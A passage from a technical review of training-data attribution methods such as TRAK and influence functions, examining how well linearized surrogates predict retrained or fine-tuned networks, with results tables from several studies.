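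In an appendix, Tong and colleagues discuss models with more parameters than examples. They add a ridge penalty on the weights, which makes the Hessians invertible under the usual convexity conditions, and write out the Newton-step and projected scores for this case. They cite existing results that support the Newton step for penalized models and argue that projection shrinks the scores at the same rates if the other conditions still hold. They don't extend the linearization theorems, and they leave a full treatment to future work.

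### Five differences between influence estimates and retraining

Tong and colleagues define true influence through exact minimizers of the loss. This leaves out any effect of where training starts and when it stops. Bae and colleagues measured these effects for influence functions, whose formula closely resembles TRAK's. They moved from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps and recorded how much the outputs changed at each one:

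- The warm-start gap appears when training without the removed example starts from the final weights instead of the original random ones.
- The proximity gap comes from penalizing distance from the final weights, which has the same effect as damping the Hessian.
- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with one that the final weights already minimize, so that unfinished training doesn't simply continue.
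- The linearization error comes from replacing the network with its surrogate and the loss with a quadratic approximation.
- The solver error comes from solving the resulting equations only approximately.

The warm-start gap can be as large as the influence itself. In the two-feature model, for example, continuing training from the final weights without example A changed nothing.

For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the average distance between outputs on the training set before and after each step. MNIST contains small images of digits, FashionMNIST contains small images of clothes, and Penn Treebank is a collection of English text. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. The rows use different kinds of output, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

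| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
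| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Only the transformer had a sizeable linearization error, about a sixth of its proximity gap. The four convolutional networks that Bae and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had linearization errors of at most 0.001, while their proximity and non-convergence gaps ranged from about 3 to 6.5.

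These tiny errors are compatible with Tong and colleagues' results because the two papers measure error differently. Bae and colleagues report absolute distances. If removing one example from thousands changes the outputs by only 0.0004 on average, a surrogate that misses the whole effect still has an error that rounds to 0.000. Tong and colleagues compare the error with the influence itself. They also measure linearization error against exact retraining, whereas Bae and colleagues measure it only after adding the penalty and replacing the loss.

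### The objective that influence functions approximate

The first three steps lead to an objective whose minimizer Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. For removed example m, it is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ;θ), f(xᵢ;θ*)) − (1/n) ℓₘ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²

Dᵢ measures how far the output on example i has moved from its value at the final weights. It is the Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output minus the value there of the loss's tangent line at the old output. For squared loss, ½(f − y)², it equals half the squared change in the output. The second term is lower when the network fits example m worse, and the third, with damping strength λ, keeps the weights near θ*. Minimizing the whole expression reduces the influence of example m while otherwise changing the network as little as possible.

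The surrogate suits this objective better than it suits retraining. Each Dᵢ has zero slope at the old output, so the network's second derivatives do not contribute to the curvature at θ*, even if training was unfinished. Before the removal term is added, the objective's curvature at θ* is therefore exactly the Gauss–Newton Hessian that TRAK uses, plus damping. When Bae and colleagues used the full Hessian of the training loss instead, the rank correlation between influence estimates and this objective fell on all four datasets they tried, from 0.91–0.94 to 0.71–0.88.

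Influence estimates also predicted changes in test loss much better under this objective than under retraining. For ResNet-20 on MNIST, the correlation was 0.81 under the objective, 0.02 under continued training from the final weights and 0.09 under retraining from the start. For a network with two hidden layers, the correlations were 0.98, 0.22 and −0.55. Multiplying every estimate by the same positive factor leaves the correlation unchanged, so these estimates could be inflated as in the three-class simulation and still correlate strongly with the actual changes.

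The poor match with retraining is less conclusive than it appears from these figures. With only 20 removals per network, correlations between about −0.45 and 0.45 are hard to distinguish from zero. The removed examples were also chosen at random, and most examples have little influence to predict. Zhang and Zhang found a close match in very wide networks, but they tested the most influential examples, whose effects should be easier to predict.

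Part of the mismatch also arises because Bae and colleagues trained the networks without the example for 50% longer than the original, so the difference included the effect of extra training. In an appendix, they instead continued training from the final weights twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference. This raised the correlation with influence estimates from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92 across the four datasets. This test is fairer because both runs are the same length, although they still start from the final weights.

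Bae and colleagues also varied one setting at a time in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Wider layers reduced the linearization error, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five differences. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. A small linearization error may therefore mean only that damping kept the weights from moving far.

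*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses the same objective for language models, and *Steering by Influence* uses that objective to justify damped influence scores at weights that aren't optimal. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* repeats Bae and colleagues' argument that earlier studies found influence functions fragile mainly because those studies tested them against leave-one-out retraining.

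Whether this objective is a good substitute for retraining depends on the use. It suits a developer who wants to find suspicious examples in an existing model's training data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the digits in a training set and ranked every example by its influence on itself. Checking the top 20% found more than 80% of the mislabelled digits. But a developer who wants to know how the model would have turned out without an example needs to predict the result of retraining, so the warm-start gap counts as error.

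## How well does the surrogate predict networks retrained from scratch on different data?

The standard test of an attribution method removes half of the training set, a much larger change than deleting one example. Refitting the surrogate adapts it to the remaining labels but keeps its gradient features fixed, whereas the retrained network learns new ones. TRAK makes a further approximation. Instead of refitting the surrogate on the smaller dataset, it adds up leave-one-out scores, each meant for the removal of a single example.

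### How the features depend on the training set

Vyas and colleagues measured how much the after kernel depends on the network's training data. They trained convolutional networks to tell dogs from horses in computer-generated images resembling CIFAR-10, with training sets of 500 to 1,024,000 images. They then fitted each network's after kernel to labelled images from scratch, without the network's baseline.

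When each network's after-kernel was fitted to as many images as the network had trained on, its test error was close to the network's at every training set size, whether the images were the original ones or new ones. This is encouraging for attribution because it means features learned from one sample can work about as well on another of the same size.

The surrogate stops matching retrained networks when the training set size changes. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images, refitted each on training sets of various sizes, and estimated how fast test error fell as the sets grew. An exponent of β means the error is roughly proportional to n^(−β) for n training images, until it nears a floor.

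| Model | Exponent | Fall in error when the data double |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch at each size | 0.307 | 19% |
| Initial tangent kernel | 0.185 | 12% |
| After kernel from 16,000 images | 0.103 | 7% |
| After kernel from 64,000 images | 0.097 | 6.5% |

The after kernels improve even more slowly than the initial kernel because their features already contain information from images that the fit never uses, which leaves less to gain from adding images to the fit. In another experiment, Vyas and colleagues fitted every kernel to only 500 images, and the test error still kept falling as the number of images used to train the original network rose to 1,024,000.

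When the surrogate is used for attribution, removing images from the refit doesn't remove their influence on the features. When Vyas and colleagues halved the training set from 64,000 to 32,000 images, the real network's test error rose from 4.1% to 5.0%, an increase of about 20%. The scaling exponent for the fixed after kernel implies an increase of only about 7%.

The gap depends on how the network is trained. With a learning rate a thousand times lower, the network's exponent fell to 0.204, close to the initial kernel's 0.185, as expected if smaller steps make training lazier. Adding a second-order term to the Taylor expansion around the starting weights wasn't enough to match the normally trained network's exponent.

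We can't predict the LDS from these experiments, because they measure average test error and the LDS concerns the output on each chosen example. All the subsets in an LDS test also have the same size, so an error that shifts every prediction equally doesn't change the ranking. The LDS depends on how the features differ between one random half of the data and another.

TRAK also partly avoids the problem of size. Park and colleagues linearize networks trained on random halves of the data, so the features come from training sets as large as those used for the retrained networks. The images still differ, since two random halves of a 50,000-image dataset share about 12,500 of their 25,000 images.

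### TRAK's scores in 2023

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels using the test described earlier, with five networks trained on each of 100 random halves of the training set. Datamodels estimate the scores directly. Building one involves training thousands of networks on random subsets and fitting a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples each subset contained.

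The table gives the LDS and, in brackets, the number of networks used to compute the scores. CIFAR-2 contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Network and data | TRAK | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5) | 0.162 (1,000) |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.145 (30,000) |
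| BERT-base, QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) |

TRAK did better than datamodels while using far fewer networks, although datamodels can overtake it with enough computation. The other gradient-based methods in the same comparison scored between 0.008 and 0.114. The score for BERT is the highest, but BERT started from pretrained weights and so was not trained from scratch.

The image scores are low in absolute terms. If the predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed, an LDS of 0.271 means TRAK's predictions explain about 8% of the variance in the retrained outputs. Using 100 networks raised the LDS to 0.516 on CIFAR-2, 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI.

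If frozen features were the main source of error, the surrogate should predict better when less data is removed. Park and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-2 scores on subsets containing 75% of the data, and the scores stayed predictive but did somewhat worse. This doesn't settle the question, because they trained only one network per subset for this comparison and larger subsets differ less from one another, so randomness in training hides more of the effect of the data.

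### What changing parts of TRAK reveals about the kernel

Park and colleagues replaced the full gradient features with the activations of the last hidden layer, which amounts to linearizing only the final layer. With 100 networks, the LDS fell from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10, from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI. In experiments by Long and by Engel and colleagues, however, classifiers using last-layer kernels were often about as accurate as those using full after kernels. Gradients from earlier layers therefore contain information about retraining that can be missed when only accuracy is compared.

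The features also improve during training. The next table shows the LDS on CIFAR-10 for gradients that Park and colleagues took at different epochs, using 100 networks and a projection to 1,000 dimensions.

| Epoch | LDS | Share of the score at epoch 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.204 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.265 | 86% |
| 15 | 0.293 | 95% |
| 25 | 0.308 | 100% |

This supports using the after kernel instead of a kernel from near the start, at least for networks that learn features. The score at epoch 5 was already two-thirds of the final score, which fits Fort and colleagues' finding that the kernel changes fastest early on. Vyas and colleagues dispute that there is a separate slow phase. On logarithmic scales, the test error of their refitted kernels fell at a steady rate from about half an epoch into training until the network had nearly fitted its data. The TRAK comparison can't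 show which view is right, partly because the factor 1 − pᵢ in the scores also changes as the network becomes more confident.

Park and colleagues suggest that TRAK models only the later part of training, when the features are roughly stable, and that the early part might explain some of the remaining error. Using features from later in training would then reduce this error but not eliminate it, because every retrained network goes through its own early phase.

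They also tested whether a single kernel could represent many networks. On CIFAR-2, averaging the networks' kernels before computing attribution scores gave an LDS of 0.120, while computing estimates from each network's surrogate and then averaging them gave 0.499. They conclude that an ensemble of kernel machines describes the networks better than one kernel machine does. This makes sense if each run learns different features, since averaging the kernels mixes those features together.

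Part of the gap may also come from averaging many projected kernels. Each kernel has only a few thousand independent features, but their average can have as many as there are training examples. It can then fit every label exactly, and TRAK loses whatever benefit it gets from a restricted set of features.

There is some evidence for such a benefit. As Park and colleagues increased the projection dimension, the LDS on CIFAR-2 rose and then fell, even though larger projections reproduce the after kernel more accurately. They suggest that projecting to fewer dimensions regularizes the linear model, which keeps it from fitting noise. In Tong and colleagues' simulations of removing a single example, however, smaller projections only made the estimates worse.

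Changes to the formula point the same way. All of these scores are for CIFAR-2 with a projection to 2,000 dimensions:

| Version of TRAK | LDS |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.499 |
| With the factors pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) restored in the curvature | 0.403 |
| With those factors and the leave-one-out denominator restored | 0.430 |
| Without the factor 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse curvature | 0.056 |

Without the inverse curvature, TRAK's score is just after-kernel similarity multiplied by 1 − pᵢ, and it loses almost all of its predictive power. So the scores must account for both the similarity between two examples' gradients and the other training examples that constrain the network in the same directions, as a refitted linear model does.

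TRAK leaves the factors pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) out of the logistic regression's curvature. Restoring them makes the formula follow the regression more closely but lowers the LDS by about a fifth. Some of TRAK's LDS therefore comes from departures from the surrogate, so it isn't a direct measure of how well the surrogate predicts retraining.

### Randomness in the retrained networks

A low LDS is just as hard to interpret, because several things lower it even when linearization adds no error. One is noise from the random seed, which sets a run's starting weights and data order. Averaging five networks removes only some of this noise from the target.

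Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the noise by repeating Park and colleagues' training recipes on a larger scale. For CIFAR-10, they trained 40 networks on each of 300 random halves, 12,000 in all. Let λ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. With R networks per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation becomes

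observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The median λ was 3.43 for CIFAR-10, so on a typical image the seed affected the output much more than the choice of training half did. For BERT on QNLI, the median was only 0.19.

With five networks per subset, even a perfect predictor would have an LDS of only about 0.75 on CIFAR-10. This figure uses the median λ for every image and assumes normally distributed outputs, an approximation that worked well in Vary and colleagues' tests. Correcting for this limit raises TRAK's score from 0.271 to about 0.35, and the score from 100 networks from 0.413 to about 0.54. On QNLI, the correction raises the score only from 0.416 to about 0.42. Seed noise therefore accounts for a substantial part of the shortfall on CIFAR-10, but not all of it, and almost none of the shortfall on QNLI.

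Using a finite number of subsets also biases the rank correlation toward zero. If the true correlation is 0.4, the bias is about 0.004 with 100 subsets and would be about 0.08 with four.

### Randomness in the scores

The attribution scores are noisy too, since they depend on the particular networks and random projections used to compute them. On CIFAR-2, TRAK had an LDS of 0.096 with one network, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100. All three use the same kind of linearization, so linearization alone can't explain the low LDS with one network.

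Vary and colleagues use a formula of the same form for this noise, with R replaced by the number of networks used to compute the scores. Fitting it to TRAK's results for one and 100 networks gives 0.205 for five networks, almost exactly the reported value, and implies about 0.61 for an unlimited number. This is a rough estimate, because TRAK averages two factors separately and the formula assumes an average of complete scores. It still suggests that most of the shortfall with one network comes from noise that averaging can remove.

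Some of that noise reflects real differences between runs, since networks with different starting weights learn different features and settle in different regions. But independent runs aren't essential. Park and colleagues computed CIFAR-10 scores from 100 checkpoints (weights saved during training). The LDS was 0.355 when each checkpoint came from a separate run and 0.329 when all 100 came from five runs. Much of the noise may therefore come from the projection or from the exact point where one takes the gradients.

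When the surrogate has more parameters than examples, many solutions fit the data. Random projection in effect selects one of them, and the retrained network may reach a different one. This can also lower the LDS, even if the gradient features are exactly right.

### Adding up the scores

The LDS also relies on the effects of training examples being additive, which can fail even for a linear model. Suppose a linear model with one feature starts with an output of zero, and its training set contains two identical examples with label 1. Trained to convergence, the model outputs 1 if either copy is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing one copy changes nothing, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. Their sum is therefore also zero, even though removing both copies changes the output from 1 to 0.

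Training on random halves of the data helps with duplicates. If each of two copies is present half the time, adding one has an average effect of 0.5, because a copy matters only when the other is missing. Park and colleagues train on random subsets partly to handle duplicates. But even the sum of these scores has a correlation of only 0.82 with the true output, and no other fixed pair of scores can do better. The linear model is exact here, so all of the error comes from summing the scores.

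How much this matters for real networks depends on which output is being predicted. Park and colleagues chose the log-odds partly because earlier work had found that datamodels, which are also sums of scores, predict it well. Methods that follow the training path also add up scores, and one in *MathaMAGICal* (2026) had an LDS of 0.57 to 0.99 over six short stretches of training. Additivity therefore doesn't rule out a high score, but these tests differ too much from Park and colleagues' to show how much additivity lowers TRAK's score.

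### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent TRAK scores are in the same range as those from 2023. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reported an LDS of 0.32 for a ResNet-9 trained on 5,000 CIFAR-2 images and 0.46 for a transformer that generates music. The LDS was about 0.17 for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2.

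Other methods built on gradients at the final weights can do much better than TRAK on the GPT-2 task. In a very similar setup, Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC, a version of influence functions. Like TRAK, EK-FAC uses the Gauss–Newton curvature, but it approximates that curvature layer by layer instead of projecting the gradients at random. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Vary and colleagues averaged the scores from ten networks and the two tests may differ in other details. But a gap this large makes it unlikely that linearization explains most of TRAK's low score on this task.

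A fairly good LDS is also weak evidence about linearization, as Zhang and colleagues' main experiment shows. They computed TRAK scores from one network and used them to predict how a different network, the ResNet-9, would behave when retrained on subsets of CIFAR-2.

| Network that supplied the gradients | Parameters relative to the ResNet-9 | LDS for the ResNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.324 |
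| Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.324 |
| Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| Tiny ResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| Logistic regression on pixels | 0.0013 | 0.054 |

The wider network's gradients did as well as the ResNet-9's own, and those of a network with 1.5% of the parameters kept about two-thirds of the LDS. None of these substitutes is a Taylor expansion of the ResNet-9, so a method can reach this LDS by capturing how data tend to affect networks of a similar design, without accurately linearizing the particular network.

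Zhang and colleagues trained a second version of each substitute to imitate the target ResNet-9's outputs. These versions matched its outputs on test images more closely, but the LDS barely changed, going from 0.099 to 0.105 for the ResNet-18 and from 0.212 to 0.208 for the tiny ResNet. This is direct evidence that reproducing a network's outputs is a different task from predicting how they change when the network is retrained on different data.

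Even TRAK scores computed from randomly initialized networks had an LDS clearly above zero, and this LDS rose as Zhang and colleagues averaged over more networks. In the GPT-2 experiment, gradients taken before fine-tuning gave an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 for gradients taken afterwards. An LDS above zero therefore doesn't show that the final weights are the best place to linearize.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the LDS evaluates a whole training procedure, including its randomness, rather than one trained model. This suits TRAK, which averages over many runs. Ilyas and Engstrom note that a method could perfectly predict the average behaviour of a training procedure and still fail to predict any specific model. The LDS cannot detect this failure because it averages over seeds.

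### Individual scores and targeted removals

The LDS tests sums over thousands of examples, so it is a weak test of whether each example has the right score. Park and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by comparing TRAK's scores with those of datamodels. For each of 1,000 test images, they computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores across the training images. The average correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 networks, 0.19 for TRAK with 20, and between 0.00 and 0.03 for two other gradient-based methods and an influence-function method.

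So TRAK finds some of the same structure as datamodels, but the two methods often differ on how important an image is. Some of this difference comes from noise in the datamodel scores, which are themselves estimates. The comparison also covers only training images with a nonzero datamodel score. The penalty used to fit datamodels sets many scores to exactly zero, so the correlation leaves out cases where TRAK correctly scores an image as unimportant.

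Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining is a more practical test. Park and colleagues did this for a model trained to match photographs with captions. For each of 100 photograph-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the training set, and retrained from scratch. This lowered the similarity that the model assigned to the pair by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.11 when they removed the 400 examples that the original model rated most similar to the pair.

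On CIFAR-10, they also used the scores to look for small sets of training images whose removal makes a retrained network misclassify a given test image. TRAK with 100 networks was about as good at this as datamodels estimated from 50,000. Both experiments involve real retraining and are better evidence for TRAK's usefulness than its LDS is. But they require only that the top of the ranking contain enough of the right examples, so a surrogate could pass even if it got the size of every effect wrong.

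## Are fine-tuned networks better approximated than networks trained from scratch?

Many of the networks that people want to explain were pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A linear surrogate should work better for these networks than for networks trained from random weights. The pretrained network already has useful features, so it may only need to combine them differently. Its outputs may also start closer to the labels, which shortens the distance that training has to cover in Chizat and colleagues' criterion for laziness. Fine-tuning is usually short and uses a low learning rate, so the weights move less.

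Retraining is also a less demanding test of the surrogate when the network is fine-tuned. To find the effect of one fine-tuning example, a developer returns to the same pretrained weights and fine-tunes again without it. These runs resemble the copies of a network that Fort and colleagues trained separately after the first few epochs, which ended in the same basin. A refit of the surrogate can also start from the pretrained weights, exactly where the network started. These advantages don't extend to attributing outputs to the pretraining data, because removing some of that data would change the starting weights.

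### Expanding around the pretrained or the fine-tuned weights

Most studies of linearity in fine-tuning expand the network around the pretrained weights to test whether fine-tuning as a whole is linear. TRAK expands it around the fine-tuned weights and has to describe only the difference between fine-tuning on one dataset and on another.

That difference can be much smaller. Suppose the two-weight network f(x) = a·relu(bx) has pretrained weights a = b = 1, full fine-tuning takes both weights to 2, and fine-tuning without some of the data takes both to 1.9. At x = 1, the network fine-tuned without that data outputs 3.61. The linear expansion around the pretrained weights predicts 2.80, and the one around the fully fine-tuned weights predicts 3.60. The errors are 0.9² and 0.1², the squares of each weight's distance from the expansion point. So the expansion around the fine-tuned weights can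 be accurate even when fine-tuning is clearly nonlinear.

Good results for the pretrained expansion don't automatically carry over to the after-kernel surrogate either. Suppose fine-tuning changes only a, from 1 to 2. The network is linear in a when b is fixed, so the pretrained expansion predicts the fine-tuned output exactly. But the derivative with respect to b doubles, and the kernel value between positive inputs x and x′ rises from 2·x·x′ to 5·x·x′. Surrogates with the old and new features would therefore respond differently to new data.

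The evidence does carry over if the pretrained expansion predicts the fine-tuned outputs and the gradient features stay nearly constant, because the two expansions are then almost the same linear model. In the GPT-2 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, gradients from before and after fine-tuning gave similar LDS values, which weakly suggests that the two expansions are similar. But the values were below 0.2, so other errors could easily hide a difference between the kernels.

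### Prompts and kernel behaviour

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct tests in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They took RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters that had learned by filling in missing words, and fine-tuned it on 14 text classification tasks. For each task they drew five training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64.

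Prompts turn the tasks into fill-in-the-blank problems. For sentiment, the prompt adds "It was ___." to each review, and the classifier compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The usual alternative is to put a new classification layer on top of the model. With prompts, a classifier using the kernel at the pretrained weights came within 3 percentage points of fine-tuning on some tasks where the gap without prompts was as large as 16 points.

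Malladi and colleagues give a theoretical reason. They proved that fine-tuning is linear with fixed features in the infinite-width limit if pretrained networks fill in the blank better as they get wider, until the loss has no slope with respect to the output on any example. Fine-tuning then needs only a tiny change. A new layer with random weights can't meet this condition because its initial outputs are unrelated to the labels. The condition is demanding, since it describes a task that the pretrained model can almost do already.

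They checked three things in practice:

- The kernel solves the task if it reaches at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning.
- Linearization holds if putting the fine-tuned weights into the pretrained expansion recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The features count as fixed if the average relative change in the kernel's entries is below 2.

Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The thresholds are lenient, since a typical kernel entry could almost triple and still pass the last test.

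The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight of those also passed the other two tests. The table shows results for eight tasks with 64 examples per class, using plain stochastic gradient descent. The last column counts the training sets on which linearization held.

| Task | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) | Kernel accuracy (%) | Linearization held (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 5 |
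| MR (sentiment) | 85.6 | 86.4 | 5 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 92.9 | 91.4 | 3 |
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 68.9 | 66.5 | 3 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 72.8 | 67.3 | 0 |
| MNLI (implication, three answers) | 68.7 | 60.4 | 0 |
| SNLI (implication, three answers) | 77.3 | 65.5 | 0 |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2 | 77.8 | 0 |

TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA (an opinion-polarity task) consistently lacked kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the prompts were the cause. For example, the TREC prompt added only a colon, and the QNLI prompt put "Yes" or "No" after questions that often can't be answered that way. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

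Two details matter for TRAK. On QNLI, MNLI and SNLI, the features passed the lenient test for staying fixed even though linearization failed, so in practice fixed features do not guarantee that linearization holds. On all six sentence-pair tasks, linearization held on fewer training sets with 64 examples per class than with 16. QNLI's full training set has about 105,000 examples, so these small experiments may make ordinary fine-tuning look more linear than it is.

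The optimizer also affects which kernel is right. Most developers fine-tune language models with Adam, an adaptive optimizer. Early in training, Adam roughly follows the sign of each gradient entry, and Malladi and colleagues showed that the matching kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′))

TRAK uses the plain inner product whatever the optimizer. When many solutions fit the data, this plain kernel and the sign kernel can lead to different ones. With 64 examples per class, a symmetric version of the sign kernel came within about three points of the plain kernel's accuracy on all but one task. But even kernels with equal accuracy may attribute outputs to different examples.

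### Low-rank adapters

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two much smaller trainable matrices. One starts random and the other at zero, so the network's outputs are unchanged at first.

LoRA is closely related to TRAK's random projection. At initialization, the adapter matrix that starts at zero has a gradient equal to the gradient of the weight matrix W multiplied by the random matrix, and the random matrix has zero gradient. The adapter's kernel therefore resembles the kernel for full fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues proved this for a large enough rank, and also showed that LoRA has kernel behaviour if full fine-tuning with gradient descent does.

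The adapter rank is often only about 8. If an example's gradient for one matrix has rank one, projecting it to so few dimensions typically changes its squared length by about half, although these errors partly cancel across many matrices. After training, both of the adapter's small matrices have nonzero gradients, so the after kernel of the adapter weights includes terms that were missing at the start.

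Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning if both are linear. With squared loss, full fine-tuning changes the training outputs by the part of the initial errors that its gradient features can express. LoRA can express only a smaller part, which depends on the starting values of the adapter matrices A and B. A surrogate for an adapted network should therefore use gradients with respect to the adapter weights, which are the weights the developer trained.

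Their analysis assumes the expansion around the pretrained weights instead of testing it. They used it to choose the adapters' starting values and got faster training and better results than existing LoRA variants, but this is at most indirect support for the expansion. They also warn that in very nonlinear models, small weight changes can produce large differences in loss, so staying close to the pretrained weights isn't enough to establish linearity.

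### Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights

A developer can make fine-tuning more linear by holding the weights near their starting point. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add the penalty ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, where θ₀ now stands for the pretrained weights. For squared loss and a constant penalty, they prove that after training time t

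‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2L·‖f(θ₀) − y‖·(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where L limits how fast the outputs can change as the weights move. Without the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to t. With it, the bound levels off at a value proportional to 1/λ.

Their bound on the gap between the network and its linearization is weaker. It grows with training time and doesn't go to zero however strong the penalty is, because the proof compares a penalized network with a linear model trained without the penalty. A very strong penalty keeps the network from changing while the linear model continues to learn.

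They measured the gap by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The experiments used AdamW and cross-entropy loss, so they fall outside the theorems. They also applied the penalty selectively, depending on the direction of the gradient. In the table, distance is how far the weights moved from their starting values, and gap is how far the fine-tuned network's outputs are from the linearized model's.

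| Penalty λ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy (%) | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |

A moderate penalty reduces accuracy only slightly, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that it brings the two models closer together, though the effect is modest. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 cut the distance by 87% but the gap by only 17%, and weaker penalties gave a larger gap than no penalty.

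The remaining gap is also large. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.54 on SST-2 without the penalty. KL divergence measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. If 0.54 is an average per example in natural-log units, it is slightly more than the divergence between a 95% confident prediction and a 50/50 one. Yet SST-2 passed every test in Malladi and colleagues' experiments. These researchers used prompts and only 128 training examples, and they judged linearization by accuracy, which can stay high even when the probabilities are wrong.

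The kernel's condition number predicted which tasks were hard. This number is the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a small constant to both. A high value means the linear model learns some patterns in the labels much more slowly than others. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel from just 32 examples before training. With adapters on the same three layers, the condition numbers were about 10 for IMDb film reviews, 39 for Yelp reviews, 451 for SST-2 and 2,320 for CoLA. Accuracy fell in the same order, from 89.5% to 73.3%.

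The sample is only four tasks. Within a task, the condition number was barely related to accuracy. On IMDb, it ranged from about 10 to 5,899 depending on which weights were trained, but accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. The paper attributes such mismatches partly to using the same added constant for every choice of weights. It also doesn't test whether the kernel predicts the effect of removing data, which attribution requires.

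### Straight-line training in reinforcement learning

Much recent fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes responses and the developer rewards those whose final answers pass an automatic check. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that most weights change roughly linearly during such training. In the main run, a straight line fitted to each weight's value over the training steps explained more than 70% of the variation for over 70% of the weights. The log-probabilities the model assigned to fixed pieces of text also changed roughly linearly. The pattern held across 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

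This is linearity in time, while the surrogate requires linearity in the weights. If the weights move along a straight line at constant speed and the outputs change at a constant rate, the network is linear along that line. But the straight-line fits are approximate, and they cover only the direction that training took. Removing data could push the weights in another direction.

Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model gave much less linear paths, and a straight line typically explained about 40% of the variation. That isn't evidence against the surrogate, because even a model that is exactly linear in its parameters usually follows a curved path in time. For example, if its error decays like e^(−t), a straight line fitted from t = 0 to t = 10 explains 48% of the variation in its output.

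Wang and colleagues have a theorem that connects the two kinds of linearity, but it assumes lazy training from the start. They argue that the paths are straight because rewards are noisy, so only frequent patterns produce a consistent push. Attribution is also harder in this setting because the model generates its own training responses. Removing one prompt changes the model and therefore the later responses it learns from, but TRAK's logistic regression assumes the remaining examples stay the same.

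### Image models that don't fine-tune linearly

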